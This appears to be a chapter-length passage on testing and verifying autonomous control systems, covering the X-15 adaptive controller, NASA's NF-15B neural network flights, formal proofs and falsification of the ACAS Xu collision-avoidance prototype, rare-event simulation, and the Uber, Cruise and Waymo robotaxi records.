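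*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The crash shows how a controller can complete dozens of flights with a serious fault that its engineers have already partly seen. A single accident cannot show that adaptive control is more dangerous than other kinds, because few crewed aircraft have used it.

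Those flights had covered almost the whole range of speeds, heights and air pressures that the X-15 could reach, and the dive began at a speed and a height each well within that range. But the earlier flights had not included a recovery from a hypersonic spin, with the gains and the tail in the state the spin had left them. Testers of an adaptive controller have to treat the previous few minutes of flight as part of the test condition, because two aircraft at the same height and speed can have different gains. They therefore have many more combinations to test than if they only had to cover speed, height and air pressure.

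Mathematical analysis can sometimes find a dangerous combination without a test flight. Jeb Orr, who worked on the re-analysis, used an early twentieth-century method called describing function analysis. It approximates how a part that behaves irregularly, such as an actuator at its speed limit, responds to a steady wave, then calculates whether the wave would sustain itself. Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation "may not have found this case".

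### Could a modern controller have saved the X-15?

Dydek and colleagues tried to answer this in 2008 with a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off course, left its planned path near the top, and spun, and the MH-96's gains oscillated. With a modern adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered from the same failure and completed the flight.

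Part of the improvement comes from how the new controller deals with surfaces that cannot move any further. Let *e* be the difference between the aircraft's motion and the desired motion, and let *e*Δ be the part of it that arises because the surfaces have reached their limit. The controller adapts only to what remains:

*e*ᵤ = *e* − *e*Δ

It therefore does not keep adjusting its parameters to correct an error that no adjustment could fix. The mathematics guarantees stability if the aircraft fits the model's assumptions.

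This is an advance on the MH-96, but Dydek and colleagues went too far when they concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with today's controllers. They assumed the 80 per cent loss, but Thompson and Welsh describe electrical noise that disturbed the gains. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin, and it did not include a pilot misreading a display. Their equations also limit how far the surfaces can move, whereas a limit on how fast they could move sustained the MH-96's oscillation.

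*Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) returns to the accident. It presents the interaction between controller and aircraft as a possible cause of the crash, and again proposes a controller that accounts for limits on how far the control surfaces can move. This work is best read as evidence that modern theory removes one known way for adaptation to go wrong, though a proof about the controller would not have prevented the arcing in the probe.

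### A network that learned in the air

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, by contrast, tested whether a neural network could adjust control commands quickly enough to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. If a control surface jams or breaks off, a conventional controller keeps sending commands that suit an undamaged aircraft. The test aircraft was the NF-15B, an early F-15 with added canards, small control surfaces ahead of the wings.

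The project involved two kinds of network. Engineers train a *pre-trained* network on the ground, using data about how the aircraft responds, and its numerical weights stay fixed in flight. An *online-learning* network changes its weights during the flight in response to what the aircraft is doing. Good flights with a pre-trained network are weak evidence of how an online-learning network will behave after ten minutes of adapting to a jammed tail.

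The online-learning work had two generations. According to NASA, the first was meant to map how a failure had changed the aircraft's aerodynamics and pass that information to the flight controls. In the second, a conventional controller calculated the control-surface movements that should produce the desired motion, and the network added corrections based on the remaining error, without trying to identify the failure. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* reports that in 2006 the team injected failures through the flight controls while the network learned in real time.

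The team introduced two main kinds of failure. In one, software changed how the canards responded to the angle of the oncoming air, which suddenly made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In the other, the software froze one of the two stabilators, the moving halves of the tail. Bosworth lists three frozen positions: the normal trimmed position, and 2 and 4 degrees from it. With half the tail frozen, a pitch command also rolls the aircraft.

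Pilots flew in close formation and tracked another aircraft, with the network on and off. They rated the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Ratings of 1 to 3 are Level 1, and ratings of 4 to 6 are Level 2. The team aimed for adaptation to improve handling by one level after a simulated failure.

Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that adaptation did help with the loss of stability. It increased the aircraft's stability margins, which measure how much conditions could worsen before control became unstable.

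The results were less favourable with a frozen stabilator. The network reduced the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll, as intended. But in formation flight with the stabilator frozen at its trimmed position, the average pilot rating worsened from 4 without adaptation to 5 with it, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. The network had made the aircraft prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and amplify it.

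Few pilots took part, so the team would have needed more ratings to determine the size of the effect. The direction of the result still matters, because an engineer who measured only the coupling would have judged the network a success.

In Bosworth's explanation, the pilots unconsciously compensated for the aircraft's uneven response. A pilot who finds that pulling back also causes a roll will soon add some opposite roll to every pull. The pitch and roll commands then arrive together, which makes it harder for the network to separate their effects. As the network removes the coupling, the pilot's correction may also become excessive, so that the pilot has to unlearn it while the network is still changing. Testing the pilot or the network alone would not reveal this interaction.

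More than one design had this problem. *Flight Test Evaluation of a Loss of Control Mitigation System* reports that flight tests of adaptive controllers at NASA showed a potential for pilot-induced oscillation. The paper's remedy was to reduce the aircraft's sensitivity to the stick when an oscillation was likely, and to apply a force to the stick so that the pilot could feel that the system was active.

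NASA placed several limits on the NF-15B's network. The team planned to test the software on a ground rig before flying it only within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes. It ran the network on a separate research processor. The aircraft was physically sound throughout because the jammed tail was simulated in software, and the team could presumably end the simulated failure by switching the software off.

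These limits made the flights reasonably safe but narrowed the evidence. The NF-15B flew with planned failures in a small range of conditions, whereas the X-15 had flown through a huge range and met its worst failure by accident. The NF-15B's pilots knew that a failure was coming and could repeat it with the network off, which is the best way to measure what adaptation adds. The flights did not test the network against torn metal, a loss of weight on one side, or a second failure that arrived while it was still adjusting to the first. Real damage can bring all of these, and it will also surprise the crew.

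### Keeping the adaptation small

NASA continued to pursue adaptive control after the X-15. The controller design for its heavy rocket, the Space Launch System, adds an adaptive part to fixed gains. This part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, explain that many other adaptive designs are impractical for such a rocket because engineers cannot analyse their stability in a sufficiently detailed model. NASA therefore chose a simple rule that engineers can relate to established measures of stability.

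In 2013, NASA tested this controller on an F/A-18 whose software made it pitch as slowly as the rocket. It flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories, some under extreme conditions. A jet cannot reproduce everything about a long, flexible rocket, so these flights were better evidence about the adaptive rule than about the whole rocket. VanZwieten (2017) reports that in test cases, adding the adaptive rule made the rocket's control significantly more robust without harming its performance under the conditions it was designed for. The MH-96 had no fixed design to fall back on above its minimum gain, and its engineers had to rely on the gain changer to find a safe value every time.

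## A collision-avoidance network that did well in simulation and was later shown unsafe

Mathematical analysis could reveal the oscillation that broke up the X-15, but simulation might have missed it. Researchers later had a similar experience with a set of small neural networks meant to keep uncrewed aircraft from colliding, which had done well in millions of simulated encounters. The networks did not change after training, and engineers had trained them to copy known answers, so they should have been much easier to check than an agent that learns to dogfight by trial and error.

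The networks were an early prototype for ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. Engineers explored them as a possible replacement for a large table of advisories. They are not the standardised ACAS Xu, so their faults are not evidence that it is unsafe.

### From a table to 45 small networks

Once a second, the prototype gives its own aircraft one of five advisories about another aircraft, the intruder. Four are turns, left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong). The fifth is "clear of conflict", which leaves the aircraft free to carry on. The choice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

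Designers had used dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from outcomes to the best action at each step, to score every advisory in every situation on a grid. If *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the score of advisory *a* in situation *s*, the system looks up the nearest grid point and picks

*a*\* = the *a* with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it left 120 million grid points and 600 million scores, which still needed more than 2 gigabytes. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) wanted a version that would run on older certified hardware, and they thought 120 megabytes would be small enough.

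Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The best two advisories often score almost the same, so a small error can swap them. The training therefore penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. The resulting network matched the table's turn advisories 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent when trained with an ordinary error measure. It occupied only 2.4 megabytes, and its advisory differed from the table's at about 2 per cent of the grid points, or roughly 2.4 million situations.

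The network was also 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each had about 11,000 parameters. They then compared the versions in simulated encounters with varied geometry and noisy sensors. A near mid-air collision is when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

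| Version | Simulated encounters | Near collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 1.5 million | 1.55 |
| One large network | 1.5 million | 1.27 |
| Updated table | 10 million | 1.47 |
| 45 networks, first version | 10 million | 1.85 |
| 45 networks, final version | 10 million | 1.45 |

The first set of 45 networks did about 25 per cent worse than the table, and the team corrected this by changing the training data. The final set did about as well as the table. It had about 20 fewer near collisions in 10 million encounters, a difference that may well be due to chance.

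This was a much larger test than any flight programme could manage and a fair comparison of average risk. But an average can stay the same or improve while a system causes new collisions in some situations, if it prevents at least as many in others. Julian and colleagues accepted that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggested formal proof as a way to check.

### What Reluplex proved about single outputs

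*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed how to check all the inputs in a stated range at once, although there are infinitely many. Each of the 45 networks has 300 internal units that calculate max(0, *x*), so each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Fixing which of the two each unit does reduces the network to linear equations, and a standard method can then determine whether any input in the range produces a forbidden output.

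Checking every combination this way is infeasible, because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The Reluplex algorithm looks for a forbidden case while letting some units temporarily break the max(0, *x*) rule, and repairs these violations one by one. It splits the problem into a unit's two possibilities only after several repairs to that unit have failed. Often, it needed to split on only about a tenth of the units. If the search finishes without finding a forbidden case, none exists.

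Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. The third concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. It covers every input for which

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, *v*(own) ≥ 980 and *v*(intruder) ≥ 960

and requires that "clear of conflict" is never the best-scoring advisory. Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction from the aircraft's nose in radians, ψ is its relative heading in radians (π would be exactly opposite), and the speeds are in feet per second. The property held for all 42 networks on which they tested it, after about eight hours of computing.

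For another property, Reluplex found an input for which a network's output did not match the table, and the team planned to fix this by retraining. A further check ran out of time. Reluplex also rounds its arithmetic for speed, so its results are not strictly guaranteed, although the team monitored the rounding error. Each result applies to only one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new proof, but a computer can rerun the proof in hours or days, which is much easier than repeating a flight programme.

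Even a proof of the third property would provide little protection against a collision. The property covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If both aircraft were at the same altitude, they could still collide even if the network satisfied the property.

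The property also covers only one output, while an encounter may involve 60 in a row. Each turn changes the geometry, and each advisory determines which network runs next. Proving a property of a single output is called open-loop verification. Closed-loop verification covers the network together with the aircraft's motion over time, and only this can show that following the advisories avoids a collision. Researchers still work on the open-loop problem, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes the ACAS Xu networks among its benchmarks.

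### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the prototype was safe in closed loop. They assumed very favourable conditions: perfect sensors, an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and immediately. They started from near collisions and worked backwards.

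1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft had been at the same altitude throughout.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the near collision.
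4. They repeated this, second by second, until either no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If no earlier state remains, the networks cannot lead the aircraft into that group of near collisions. If the search reaches a state beyond the system's range, it has found a path from an ordinary starting position to a near collision.

The third step is possible only with a finite number of states, so Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and angles before running the networks. Because rounding slightly changed the system they searched, they replayed each dangerous path on the original networks without rounding.

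The search usually found a dangerous path in less than a minute, and the original networks failed too. In one case, the two aircraft started at the same altitude, 61,462 feet apart. The uncrewed aircraft was flying at 114 feet per second (78 miles per hour), and the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 feet per second (750 miles per hour). If both had flown straight, the intruder would have crossed behind the slower aircraft and passed more than 4,200 feet away. But when they were about 54,500 feet apart, the networks began commanding a right turn that lasted 54 seconds and turned the uncrewed aircraft almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The two aircraft came within 254 feet of each other.

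Bak and Tran also found a near collision at more ordinary speeds, with the uncrewed aircraft flying at 76 miles per hour and the intruder at 266. This case answers the possible objection that a drone will rarely meet an intruder flying at almost the speed of sound. Shortly before the near collision, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, and the intruder direction fed to the networks jumped from −π to π. The two numbers describe the same direction, but a network that has not learned this may treat them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the failure.

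These cases are consistent with the simulation results, because the networks could have a low average rate of near collisions and still steer an aircraft into one that it would otherwise have avoided. Bak and Tran searched the networks but not the table, so the cases do not show that compression caused every failure. In another of their cases, the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range and the slow aircraft still could not get out of the way, so the table might well have failed there too.

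The same method produced a proof for a narrower range of conditions. If the uncrewed aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the version with rounded inputs was safe against every intruder allowed by the assumptions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. A developer could build the rounding into the real system so that the proof applied to the software that flies. The proof would still be of little use for a drone that cruises at 78 miles per hour, because that is about 114 feet per second, far below the speeds it covers.

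### Why ordinary simulation misses rare failures

Bak and Tran also looked for the failures by random simulation, drawing speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical gap between them was closing, the average was 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters. A tester who ran 1.5 million encounters of the second type would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

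Simulation can find rare failures much more reliably if testers deliberately make the dangerous conditions common. Suppose a near collision happens only when an intruder turns unusually sharply and the pilot responds late. If each of these happens independently in one encounter in 1,000, the near collision happens once in a million encounters. A million ordinary simulations would have a 37 per cent chance of missing it.

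*Importance sampling* makes the unusual conditions common and corrects for this afterwards. If each condition occurs in half of the runs, 1,000 runs will contain about 250 near collisions. The tester then gives each one a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test:

*w* = (0.001 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.000004

The estimated rate is 250 × 0.000004 / 1,000, which is one in a million. Ordinary simulation would need more than 300 million runs to estimate it as precisely.

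The correction is only as accurate as the probabilities used in it. If pilots respond late in 10% of sharp turns, perhaps because sharp turns surprise them, the true rate is one in 10,000, and the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100. The tester also has to know which conditions to make common.

Adaptive stress testing helps with that last problem by searching for dangerous conditions. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to cause failures in a simulator. Their search program controls the surroundings of the system under test, such as how pilots fly when they have no advisory to follow. It receives a large reward for a near collision, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if the encounter ends without one. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of what it made happen. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying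 the probabilities, so among the paths that end in a near collision, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

Lee and colleagues used this method on a prototype of ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, and found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters they searched. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an advisory, so one pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the program then searched for near collisions, so 18 per cent is not a failure rate. The search may also have missed near collisions in the other 82 encounters, so they do not prove the system safe.

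A second version of the method searches for cases in which a new system fails and an older one does not. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor. It would be equally useful for a retrained agent, because it can find situations outside the old tests that the agent handles worse than it did before retraining.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of dangerous events, combined with the huge number of variables in a driving scene, is the underlying reason driverless cars are hard to make safe. They think the same problem affects aerospace systems and medical diagnosis, where it is hard to detect a rare disease without many false alarms. A safety monitor would have this difficulty too. If one moment in a million were dangerous, a monitor that caught 99.9 per cent of dangerous moments and raised a false alarm in only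 0.1 per cent of safe ones would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. The F-16's pilots switched off warning systems that gave too many false alarms.

The ACAS Xu prototype suggests that the rarity of failures is an easier problem than the number of possible inputs. Some of its failures were far too rare for ordinary simulation to find, but a directed search found failures almost at once because the system had only seven inputs and a simple model of motion. A driverless car's cameras provide vastly more inputs, and nobody can list all the dangerous combinations and work backwards from them.

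### How far closed-loop proof reaches

Bak and Tran's method only runs the networks, so it works on large ones, but not on ones with many inputs. With 50 possible values for each input, five inputs give about 300 million combinations and ten give about 100 million billion. Reluplex and similar methods avoid listing the input combinations, but they must analyze the network's internal computations, which becomes harder as the network grows.

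A system that steers into an intruder even with perfect sensors has a real fault, but a proof of safety that assumes perfect sensors does not show that a system is safe when its sensors are wrong. Bak and Tran describe an earlier analysis of a similar system that could account for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots. To keep this manageable, the analysis used smaller networks and a single fixed speed for each aircraft, and it still took 227 hours of processor time.

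A collision-avoidance guarantee has to assume something about how the intruder will fly, because no system can guarantee escape from a faster aircraft that is trying to hit it. Such an assumption is reasonable for civil traffic, but in a dogfight it removes the most important part of the problem, since the opponent will manoeuvre to make things as difficult as possible.

Someone also has to specify what "safe" means. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. A rule against running red lights would count this as a failure, and listing all the justified exceptions may be impossible. The paper therefore proposes estimating how often a measure such as the time to collision becomes dangerously small, instead of trying to prove that the car always behaves correctly.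 According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), people can still express only a limited range of properties for neural networks, and scaling up the methods also remains a challenge.

Closed-loop tools have improved, but the problems they can solve remain small. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tested a new tool and five others on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The tools calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach, then check whether it stays out of danger and arrives at its goal. If the set includes too many states the system can't reach, the result is inconclusive even for a safe system. The requirements held in eight of the problems, and the new tool certified six of them. The largest problems it certified were a cruise controller and an attitude controller, each with six variables describing the system's motion.

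None of the tools could certify a quadrotor model with 12 variables, or a simplified spacecraft docking model with only four. The new tool did calculate the reachable states of an aircraft model with 12 variables, but that model did not meet its safety requirement. Modeling a dogfight between two such aircraft would take about 24 variables, not counting sensors or weapons.

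## Robotaxis: permits, mileage and the rare events that followed

The proofs that worked for small collision-avoidance networks cannot yet cover a driverless car, so most of the evidence about these cars comes from the road. By mid-2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, a far longer record than that of any aircraft flown by a learned agent. This makes it possible to compare what the cars' early runs seemed to show with what happened later.

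A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a driver. Learned components usually recognise objects and predict how they will move, while engineers' hand-written rules govern some of what the car does next. Either can cause a crash, and hand-written rules contributed heavily to the first pedestrian death.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

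The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour and still had ample room to stop. The software had to classify her before it could predict where she would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an object in the "other" category would stay where it was. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and started a new prediction.

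| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

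The sensors tracked her until the crash. A few successive positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

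With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the car held back its brakes for one second, without alerting the operator, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that, it could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

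Removing the one-second pause would probably not have been enough. At 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², more time than was left.

Uber's converted Volvo came with emergency braking that could recognise pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had removed a proven safeguard and relied on the operator, whereas the X-62A's engineers had kept one between the agent and the aircraft.

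The operator was looking down towards her phone from 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. During the drive, she had looked that way for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and long uneventful supervision tends to produce complacency. A second employee had sat in each car until the autumn of 2017, when Uber switched to one operator per car so that it could run more cars. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes.

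Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. If a single unchanged model had made all those runs without a death, the zero-failure formula would rule out a fatal crash rate above about one in 17,000 runs. Even that modest limit would apply only to the car with an attentive operator. If the operator braked for someone crossing mid-block when the software was about to fail, the run would still count as one without a death.

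### The ride planned for Uber's chief executive

Uber's self-driving division had been preparing a ride for Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017 and considered closing the division. Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* that the cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo had reported nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California. The different roads, and any difference in what the companies counted as an intervention, are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

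The ride was planned for April 2018, and Uber's total test mileage rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash (Matousek, *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*). The Arizona team wanted a ride without human intervention and saw the visit as "a critical opportunity to demonstrate their progress", according to the New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Khosrowshahi cancelled the visit, and Uber said the cancellation had nothing to do with the crash (Fortune, 2018).

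These reports show that people in the division cared about the ride. A later Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and accounts from seven current and former employees, alleges that in November 2017 a product manager asked engineers to limit "bad experiences" to one per ride for a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. It also alleges that two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. Some employees linked this decision to the wish to please Khosrowshahi.

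In the email, the engineers gave safety as the reason. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers, and that in a real emergency the operator should already have taken over. Uber similarly told the NTSB that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software had real trouble with false alarms, and employees told Business Insider that it could mistake the shadows of branches for obstacles, though Uber denied this.

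The claim that the ride led Uber to suppress the braking is therefore plausible but unproven. Engineers who feared false alarms and managers who wanted a smooth ride would both have favoured this change, and the timing of two emails cannot show which motive mattered more. According to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi said "we have screwed up" when employees later questioned him about the self-driving division. He admitted that the company deserved some of the blame for the crash, but that admission does not show why the engineers suppressed the braking.

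Whatever the motive, the change shows that a developer can make a ride smoother by making the car react to fewer hazards. It would have made Khosrowshahi's ride more comfortable, but it also made the car less able to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

### California's permits and Cruise's first million miles

By 2023, two companies were running cars in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel, and both had begun to compare themselves with human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported that the company's cars had two collisions of a kind that a driver would normally report to the police in their first million driverless miles. In the spring of 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, published a comparison claiming that its cars had about half as many collisions in their first million driverless miles as human drivers in similar conditions.

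A million miles is a small sample for comparing Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers. Two collisions in that distance are consistent, at the 95 per cent level, with any true rate between 0.24 and 7.2 per million miles. The national figure for human drivers, 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, is near the middle of that range. Cruise could count more minor collisions because they are more frequent, but they provide little information about serious injuries.

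In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run cars without a safety driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may charge passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city had objected that the cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews.

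A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger, and the DMV asked Cruise to scale back its operations. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes this background and then the crash that ended Cruise's service less than eight weeks after the vote. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, worked from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and the other a technical analysis of the crash.

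### How the Cruise car lost track of a person

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman began to cross a San Francisco street against the signal. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were approaching her from the far side of the junction. She walked through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The car accelerated throughout the 2.6 seconds the woman was in its lane, more than doubling its speed, because a learned component had predicted, correctly, that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. The component also predicted that her path would cross the Nissan's, but no part of the software evaluated what would happen if the two collided. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour, and its driver fled.

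The Cruise car stopped tracking her reliably 0.9 seconds after that impact. She entered its lane about 21 feet ahead, and the technical analysis found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked immediately. It braked only just before it hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. It braked because it had detected an object in the road, but it had not identified the object as the woman it had been tracking.

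The car classified the collision using its tracking from the last moments before the impact. By then, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, and it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The designers wanted the car to clear the road after a side impact, so it began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after stopping. This manoeuvre was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the chance of another crash.

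The woman was under the car, which dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. One of its side cameras captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped only because one of its wheels was slipping against her body, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Both the Cruise car and Uber's detected a person and then lost information about where that person had been. Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track someone through such an impact, and one called the idea an "insane hypothetical". The full sequence was rare, but a person under a car after a collision is a foreseeable danger that testers can stage with a dummy. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging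 without better tracking, by requiring a remote employee's confirmation before the car moved after hitting a pedestrian.

### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over. They saw the woman on the bonnet in a short video and could hear the bumps. According to Koopman, they seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning.

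In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise staff relied on a video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. Poor internet connections kept some officials from seeing it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The Quinn Emanuel report blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and called the suspension the result of a "self-inflicted wound".

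Regulators who rely on a company's mileage also rely on that company to report what went wrong. Even if Cruise had reported every crash on time, a count of collisions would not have shown the dragging, which was the most serious part of this event. The impact and the dragging count as one collision, the same as a crash that only scratches a bumper.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has a much longer record and publishes much more about it. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

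The comparison estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that every robotaxi company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers then give more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because human drivers crash more often in a dense city centre than in a suburb.

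| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The percentages come from Waymo, and the counts are calculated from them. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exactly right, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Even so, chance cannot explain reductions of this size. Waymo's crash counts include all these crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

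Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes it assumes human drivers do not report to the police. This correction is questionable because reporting may differ from city to city. Without it, the expected number would fall to about 700 and the reduction to 74 per cent. The figures for serious injuries and airbags do not use this correction. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, though human drivers crash more often late at night.

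Waymo's cars avoided the most crashes at junctions, where they had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The figures for single-vehicle crashes are 2 and 72, for pedestrians 7 and 93, and for cyclists 9 and 65. The percentage reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

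The newest peer-reviewed study in this series, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crash rate at junctions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reaches a consistent result without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types. If the rate of one type falls by more than the total rate, that type must make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. This method avoids errors in mileage but cannot show whether the total has fallen.

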